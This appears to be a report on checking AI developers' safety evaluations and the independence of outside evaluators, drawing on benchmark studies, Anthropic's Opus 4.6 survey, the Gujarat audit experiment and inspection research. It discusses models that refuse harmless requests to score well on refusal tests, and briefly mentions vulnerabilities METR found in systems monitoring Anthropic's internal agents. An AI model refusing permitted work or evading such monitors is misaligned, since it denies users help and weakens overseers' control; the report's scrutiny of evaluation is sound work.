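| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Errors fell as the time increased, regardless of which model was newer. Three averages cannot prove that time was the cause, and Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences. But a real attacker would have more than four days, and the trials don't show how many errors would remain after a month.

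### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Many published safety scores come from benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can run on many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores measure anything other than general ability. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among the 26 chat models.

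They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behavior.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
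| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

A company could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work, and truthfully report progress on ETHICS or TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It would be harder with the sycophancy benchmark, on which more capable models did worse. The criticism doesn't apply to tests of dangerous abilities, which are supposed to measure what a model can do. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, not that the benchmark is good.

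Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, later ran 53 newer models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks presented as measuring the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly, so a developer could pick the one that ranks its model highest.

One example is accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. A question might mention that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks may also occur because a concept like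 bias is broad, so it does not prove that a benchmark is badly made.

A single score can also combine several behaviors. HarmBench, the fourth set that Stewart and colleagues examined, was not too easy, with an average pass rate of 67%. But 100 of the 398 items they used ask for copyrighted text, and the rest concern topics such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. If a model went from refusing 40% of the copyright requests to refusing all of them, its overall score would rise by 15 percentage points, even if it still answered every question about weapons. Stewart and colleagues found that at least three separate tendencies explained the models' answers much better than one did.

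### Why refusal rates mislead

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals. In guidance published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic warned developers against relying on refusal rates alone. Its example was users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that, when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

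Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Desai and colleagues' results support this, since models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on tests of unnecessary refusal. A model may therefore score well on one by doing worse on the other.

The guidance also criticizes single-message tests, because users can lead a model toward a harmful answer gradually. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Anthropic simulates whole conversations and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This standard is much stricter than a single-message test, even if the user doesn't escalate. A model with a 2% chance of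 a bad answer at each turn passes a one-message test 98% of the time, but gets through ten turns only about 82% of the time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed rely on single-turn tests.

### No failure level, or one that no longer applies

If a developer doesn't set a failing score in advance, it can find a reason to be reassured by almost any result. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's framework had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no Cybench score could have crossed one. Anthropic acknowledged that all its current cyber tests had become too easy for the model and that it needed harder ones.

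*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One such assumption might be that a model scoring below 50% could not help with an attack. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman asks only that companies say what results would change their minds, and remarks that this should be easy. Anthropic now gives similar advice to others in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for a grant program, which asks researchers to state precisely what they are measuring, for example what counts as a pass or a fail.

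A developer can also set a level and then abandon it after the model reaches it. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's framework required further safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To rule out that ability, the company had set levels on a series of short research tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached most of them. Anthropic then said the tasks no longer provided useful evidence and that it would stop using them.

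Anthropic had a reasonable argument for this. A model that can't do short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but a model that can do them may still fail at work that lasts for weeks. The company also left the capability threshold unchanged. But it had lost its main measured evidence that the model was below that threshold, and it replaced that evidence with a survey of 16 employees, without setting in advance what result would count as failing.

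The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16 in the system card.

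METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
- A heading in the survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.
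- Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied higher risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so "0 of 16" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

For this survey, Anthropic also deliberately included employees who used its models less, whereas its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. The company argued that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But people with less experience of a model may underestimate it, and METR doubted that they could judge what better tools would make possible.

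A company can be right about its model even if its test could not have shown it to be wrong. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a major field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original evidence.

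Anthropic has since introduced a scored test of whether models can substitute for its researchers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, an unreleased model scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Scores make the trend easier to follow, but they are reassuring only if Anthropic decides what score would count as failure before it tests the next model.

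### Telling selection from immature science

An easy pass is weak evidence that a developer arranged it, because academic researchers with no product to defend make many of the same mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarizes a review of 445 papers that introduced or studied AI benchmarks, and only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evaluators and companies told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anthropic had already written in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluation suites were limited as indicators of capability or safety.

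Immature methods should produce some mistakes that make a model look safer than it is and others that make it look more dangerous. A developer that selects its evidence has no reason to keep the second kind. An investigator can check for this difference in several ways.

| What to check | Suggests deliberate selection | Suggests immature science |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the faults | Nearly all make the model look safer | Some make it look more dangerous |
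| Timing of changes | The developer drops tests soon after bad results | It changes tests on a schedule set beforehand |
| Effort | Strong elicitation for advertised abilities, weak for dangerous ones | Similar effort for both |
| Available remedies | The developer ignores a cheap, known fix | No good method exists yet |
| Stakes | Failure would have delayed a release | Nothing depended on the result |

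The evidence on Opus 4.6 is mixed. Most of the survey's faults bias it toward a reassuring result, and several would have been very easy to fix, for example by adding an answer for "less than 1%". Anthropic dropped its research tasks only after the model had done well on them. This pattern fits Karnofsky's account of pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities.

Other details suggest that Anthropic wasn't hiding the danger. In the system card, it generally reported average scores for the abilities it was advertising, but the best score from 30 trials for most of its tests of autonomous research. It disclosed the 427-fold speedup and the five worrying survey answers. It also applied the two safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required, stronger security and a published case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptably low, so it gained little from the disputed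 pass. Immature methods and some pressure to reach a reassuring answer explain this record better than deliberate selection does.

Checking what a developer stood to gain can also resolve suspicion about a score. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult programming problems, just under Anthropic's threshold of 22.5. But Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to that threshold, so it had nothing to gain from a score just below it.

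Outsiders can rarely check the timing of changes or the number of unpublished tests, because the evidence is in the developer's files. An official with access should ask for a dated log of every evaluation run, including abandoned ones, and for the messages in which staff decided to replace a test. If the log lists ten tests and the system card lists three, the official can check whether the other seven were broken or were omitted because their results were unwelcome. OpenAI's guidance would make part of this record routine, since OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the system tested, the budget and their checks for distorted results. It does not ask them to report what result would have counted as failure.

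## Checking the independence of evaluators and auditors

A developer can answer doubts about its own tests by bringing in outsiders. A third-party evaluator tests the model, usually with access the developer grants. An auditor uses non-public records to check the company's claims and procedures against a standard. Either can expose a weak test or a missing result, but only if it can report bad news about the company that gave it access without serious harm to itself. The strongest evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India.

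### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

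*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

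The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made back-checks, unannounced visits in which they repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
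4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also did back-checks at plants still under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
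|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while the back-checks found that only 41% did. The back-checks give the bunching test a better comparison, because the researchers could use a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same plant instead of predicting one from a curve. They also ruled out the innocent explanation that plants had carefully kept their emissions just under the limit, since the back-check readings would then have clustered there too.

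Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to respond. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them.

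### What the design cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. A central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring anything.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent back-check there.

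Back-checks deter auditors with many clients more than those with few. If an auditor falsifies its findings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that reports on two models a year would face only a 36% chance of a check that year. A regulator copying the Gujarat design for AI should therefore repeat part of nearly every evaluation.

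### Familiarity, training and payment

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

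*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a research summary from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that auditors trained in auditing found more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not find significantly more. A physics doctorate may therefore be a poor guide to how well an evaluator will investigate a company.

Because these auditors were not assigned at random, other differences between factories could explain part of the pattern. The study also counts the violations auditors reported, not the number that existed. But the finding on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the finding on returning auditors supports rotating them.

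### The market for AI evaluation

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than chance would explain. The paper includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some.

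Two evaluators with the same main funder could share that funder's priorities, even if neither takes money from the developer. A reader should therefore not assume that each outside evaluator named in a system card gives an independent opinion.

The field of AI evaluators is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialized private evaluators, along with a few government bodies such as the UK's AISI. Most evaluators test models and do not examine the companies that build them as a whole.

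The developer usually invites or hires the outside evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms in both cases. An evaluator that refuses payment removes one conflict of interest but still depends on the company for access and sometimes for permission to publish.

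The clearest evidence of unequal bargaining power is how little time evaluators get. NPR reports that SecureBio told readers OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model but gave it four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

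In Gujarat, an audit price below the cost of the work was a sign that auditors were cutting corners. A four-day evaluation deserves similar suspicion, but SecureBio, unlike the Gujarat auditors, disclosed the problem. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), AEF-1 calls for such disclosures and also sets conditions on access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

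METR has disclosed several of its own ties to AI companies. It says it takes no payment from these companies or their employees, but it uses some of their products without paying for all the computing power, and it values working with unreleased models. METR acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR also reports that METR shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

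### Do evaluators lend developers false credibility?

Some critics who worry about catastrophic AI risk think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that evaluators can't risk antagonizing the companies that grant them access, while the companies gain credibility from naming an evaluator in a system card. They also object that evaluation lets a developer proceed unless an outsider shows that the model is dangerous, when the burden should be on the developer to show that it is safe.

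Another criticism is that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

Defenders say the expertise is scarce, so capable evaluators will nearly always have former colleagues inside the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, made this point to NPR. Defenders also argue that lawmakers can require outside evaluation more easily once people know how to do it. Illinois has passed an audit requirement, which gives this argument some support.

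The best reply to doubts about an evaluator's independence would be a record of unwelcome findings. METR made detailed criticisms of Anthropic's survey on automated research, and in March 2026 it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

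The November report is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

METR's record is also weak evidence about evaluators that developers pay. It does show that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still speak out. The criticism about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because even an honest evaluator can test only for the dangers it has the time and access to examine. A developer that presents the results as proof of safety is claiming more than the evaluator found.

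### New laws on audits

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. According to Mondaq's summary of the law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general on request.

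However, the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The company therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee, as plants did in Gujarat. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it probably does not remove the auditor's wish to keep the client.

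The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accepted standards for auditing frontier AI safety hardly exist yet. The auditor also assesses compliance with the law, so even one willing to report every violation will find few if the developer's framework is vague.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations, expert bodies that assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. To qualify, an organization must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require any developer to obtain an evaluation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

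State approval could keep out evaluators who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest. But if developers choose freely from the approved list, evaluators still have a reason to become known as lenient. The Gujarat auditors also held state certificates.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators. Both companies have also promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

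Embedded evaluators can examine what a test of the finished model would miss, such as whether staff follow up on warnings about the company's own AI agents. In the first of two early trials, one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. In the second, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

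Anthropic announced its first longer partnership on September 18, with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

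Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a published letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the conflict.

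In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and plans longer engagements.

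| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who may publish | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Presumably the developer | General auditing standards; developer's own framework | Developer publishes a summary; officials can get the full report | First audits not required until 2028 |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled at launch | Not settled at launch | Partnership announced |
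| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | METR chooses its methods | METR | Access began in October |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR says it takes no company money; the others' funding is unclear | OpenAI has described a task for each | Public reports planned | Agreements signed in November |

An evaluator needs months inside a company to understand its systems, but that long stay may also make the evaluator report fewer problems. In the factory study, auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. A developer could keep the same evaluation group but rotate the individuals, or a second group could periodically repeat some of the work.

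### A short independence test

These questions apply the evidence from Gujarat and the factory audits to any outside evaluator or auditor.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects it, and who can drop it? | An outside body assigns it for a fixed term | The developer can replace it after a bad report |
| Who pays? | A pooled fund, at a rate that covers the work | The developer, which also buys or sells other services |
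| Who decides what to examine and what counts as failure? | The evaluator or a public standard | The developer |
| Who may publish? | The evaluator, which also says when a redaction affects its conclusions | The developer chooses what to release |
| Who checks the evaluator? | Another group repeats a sample of its work | Nobody |

An evaluator's unfavorable findings are credible even when its independence is in doubt, because a dependent evaluator has a strong incentive to soften bad news. Checking independence matters most when the evaluator reports no problems.

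METR's work inside Anthropic meets some criteria for independence but not others. It does badly on selection, because Anthropic chose METR, committed on its own to embedding evaluators, and can presumably choose someone else if it dislikes the results.

Payment is much less of a concern, since The Straits Times reported that METR would take part using its own funding. The remaining concern is access, because METR's research depends partly on models that only companies like Anthropic can provide. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity and treats financial or operational dependence as a threat to their independence.

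METR also has considerable freedom in what it examines. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff have almost as much access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team. METR says it controls its own research methods, but no public standard yet defines what a sufficient investigation would include.

METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But the right to publish conclusions is worth less if the company can remove the evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings in METR's November report that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish says that report was separate from the embedded program. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended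 them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development.

His reason is plausible, but readers cannot judge whether each deletion was necessary. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers only a narrow right to redact and having the evaluator state whether any deletion matters to its conclusions. METR did tell readers that important findings were missing, so they at least know where its public case is incomplete.

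The arrangement also lacks a regular back-check. SecureBio or Accenture, which also work with Anthropic, could repeat a sample of METR's tests with the same access. Until someone does, METR's independence rests mainly on its separate funding and its freedom to publish. That puts it in a stronger position than the old Gujarat auditors, but the developer still decides which evaluators get access.

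## How inspectors test whether a procedure is followed

An outsider with access to a developer's internal files, as METR has at Anthropic, still has to decide what to look at. Financial auditors, hospital surveyors and food inspectors have long faced the same problem. Most of their methods for checking whether people follow written procedures require little technical knowledge of AI.

### Design, operation and outcome

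Auditors use the word "control" for a procedure that should prevent or catch a problem. Suppose a developer requires two managers to approve every copy of a model's weights. This control is well designed if it would stop unauthorized copying when staff follow it. Operating effectiveness is the separate question of whether the control worked in practice over a given period.

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses how a company protects the data and systems in its care. For a Type 1 report, the accountant checks whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. In the example, a Type 1 auditor might confirm that the software demands two approvals. A Type 2 auditor would also sample the copies made since January and check each for both approvals. A customer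 who hears that a developer "has SOC 2" should ask which type, though neither covers tests for dangerous abilities.

An auditor can also test the outcome, for example by hiring specialists to try to steal the weights. If they succeed by a route that needs no approval, the weights were unsafe even though the control was working. If they fail, the weights may be secure, or the specialists may not have been good enough. Outcome tests are therefore most useful alongside tests of controls. They are often impossible for catastrophic risks, so auditors have to rely on tests of controls more than they would like.

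American prosecutors consider similar distinctions when they decide how to treat a company accused of a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists three questions:

1. Is the compliance program well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

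According to JD Supra, the department calls a program that exists only in documents a "paper program". The question about resources and power is the easiest to overlook. A safety team of four may finish every required test in a quiet month but fall behind when two models are due for release in the same week. An investigator should ask how much computing time the team requested, how much it received, and whether it can stop a release or only advise against one.

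### Following one case and repeating a step

Inspectors often begin by following one case from start to finish. In a hospital, they might follow a patient from admission through tests and treatment to discharge. At each step they ask to see the record staff made at the time and to speak to the person who made it. This quickly exposes steps that exist only in the manual and handovers for which nobody is responsible. One case can't show how common a fault is, but it helps inspectors decide which steps to check in a larger sample.

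The inspector should choose which case to test. A developer may have dozens of models and internal tools, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", where an audit correctly finds the flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere.

The inspector then repeats a step to see whether the result is the same, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they measured pollution again. For an AI evaluation, the easiest way is to regrade a batch of the model's stored answers, but this tests only the scoring. Rerunning the evaluation takes more work but also tests whether the developer's account of its method is complete. Scores vary between runs, so the inspector should decide beforehand how large a difference would need an explanation.

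### How many records to check

If a share *p* of all records is defective, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one defective record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of items are defective, a random sample of 25 will include at least one defective item with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The probability drops to 72% if only 5% are defective.

| Share of records that are defective | Sample of 5 | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 |
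|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 45% |

The EU code requires at least five inputs and outputs for each evaluation, but a sample of five would usually miss a fault that affects one record in ten. Even a sample of 25 would contain no defects about one time in twenty if 11% of the records were defective. And a single defect can cause a disaster if, for example, it lets someone steal the model's weights.

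The formula assumes that the inspector draws the sample at random. If 20 of a company's 200 records are defective and the company chooses which 25 to hand over, it can choose only good ones, and the chance of finding a defect falls from 93% to zero. An employee asked for "some examples" will naturally pick the tidy ones, even without intending to deceive. A federal inspector general's report on American hospital inspections called for more random selection of records, according to Relias Media's *OIG’s blast of JCAHO/HCFA hospital surveys raises the bar for QI directors*.

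The 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, shows what can happen when a company controls the evidence. Arconic, which made the tower's cladding, had commissioned fire tests that gave very poor results for one way of installing it. The official inquiry found that Arconic concealed these results from the British Board of Agrément, the private body that certified the cladding, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*. The inquiry also blamed the certifier, finding that certification bodies had not made sure their certificates were correct and supported by test results, The Independent reports.

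Random selection from an incomplete list has the same weakness, so the inspector must also check that the list is complete. Defects may also cluster. Suppose 10 of 500 test runs are defective, all among the 50 runs in the last week before release. A random sample of 25 from all 500 would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, while a sample of 25 from the last week would almost certainly find at least one. An inspector who suspects that pressure causes mistakes should take an extra sample from the busiest period, but should not treat its defect rate as typical of the year.

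### Independent records and private interviews

A team can easily falsify one log entry, but keeping the records of several systems consistent with it is much harder. Suppose a developer reports an evaluation with 300 attempts, each using eight chips for two hours. The company's computing records should then show about 4,800 chip-hours. If they show 500, most of the attempts ended early or never took place, or the team ran them somewhere else. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of compute accounting, partly because it may reveal models that the company didn't disclose to the auditor. The paper notes that gaps can also mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities.

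Interviews can explain what the records leave out. Managers tend to know the policy, but inspectors also need to hear from junior staff, who know how recent work was done. Inspectors should interview the two groups separately, since few people will contradict their manager in the same room. Asking an engineer to open the last evaluation they ran and explain each step works better than asking whether they follow the procedure, because it is easy to just answer yes.

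### Visiting without warning

Even a short warning seems to change what inspectors find. Health inspectors in Las Vegas often visit several restaurants in one casino or mall on the same trip, so every restaurant after the first has some notice. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) compared different visits to the same restaurant, across 1,312 restaurants. Inspectors found 31% more critical violations when a restaurant came first than when it came later. The difference was concentrated in problems that staff could fix quickly.

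From May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by scheduled video call, which gave them longer notice, while inspectors kept making surprise visits to most other establishments. Video can miss problems such as a dirty floor, so *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) separately analyzes five violations that staff had to test for on camera, for instance with a thermometer. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations. When surprise visits resumed, total violations were 25% above their pre-pandemic level, which suggests that kitchens had become less careful while they knew when the inspector was coming.

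*Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* found that unannounced inspections in Finland were 2.4 times as likely as announced ones to end in one of the two lowest grades. It also found that companies apparently often neglected the tests they were supposed to run on their own products unless inspectors checked regularly, possibly because the tests were expensive. Frontier AI developers' evaluations are also expensive tests of their own products.

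The best-designed study, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), found no clear effect from surprise visits. It was a randomized trial at 23 Danish public hospitals, all of which expected surveyors in the two days before a scheduled meeting with management. The surveyors visited 11 hospitals when expected and the other 12 about three months early. They found shortfalls on 4.0% of items at the hospitals visited early and 3.5% at the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

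The trial has two limitations. The results did not count toward accreditation and stayed private, so the hospitals that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. The estimate is also imprecise. It excludes the five-point difference the researchers had expected, but not an increase of 2.5 points, which would mean that inspectors found about 70% more problems on surprise visits. An effect as large as the one in Las Vegas would be well within that range. The Danish result is good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing depends on the inspection, but a developer whose release depends on passing has much more reason to prepare.

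Unannounced visits can also be predictable. The organization that accredits most American hospitals used to make surprise visits about 18 months into its cycle, and focused on areas where hospitals had done badly the year before. Relias Media's *JCAHO's one concession* quotes an official who admitted that hospitals therefore "knew when to worry about it".

Staff may also behave differently once an inspector has arrived. *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Miller, 2017) reports that patients in American hospitals during unannounced inspections were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than patients treated a few weeks earlier or later. The difference didn't seem to come from anything on the inspectors' list, such as infection control, and the researchers attributed it to greater vigilance. Inspectors may therefore see better care than usual,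 and their checklists may miss what makes it better. To see usual care, inspectors can use records from the weeks before the visit, if staff can't alter them.

Inspections may improve compliance, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pooled five studies and estimated that inspections reduced the risk of non-compliance by 32%. The uncertainty ranged from a 55% reduction to a 1% increase, and results differed widely across the studies.

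Surprise inspections of a developer are most useful for catching problems that staff could fix in an hour, such as monitoring that someone has switched off or an approval that nobody recorded. Surprise matters less for a three-week evaluation, because nobody can produce a convincing one overnight.

### Protecting people who report problems

An employee may know about a skipped test that no sample would catch. Inspectors can make reporting safer by interviewing enough people that a tip doesn't point to any one of them, and by leaving out details that only one person could have known. They should also test the reporting channel, as the New York State Comptroller's staff did when they made test complaints about hiring software, because a well-designed hotline may still never lead to an investigation.

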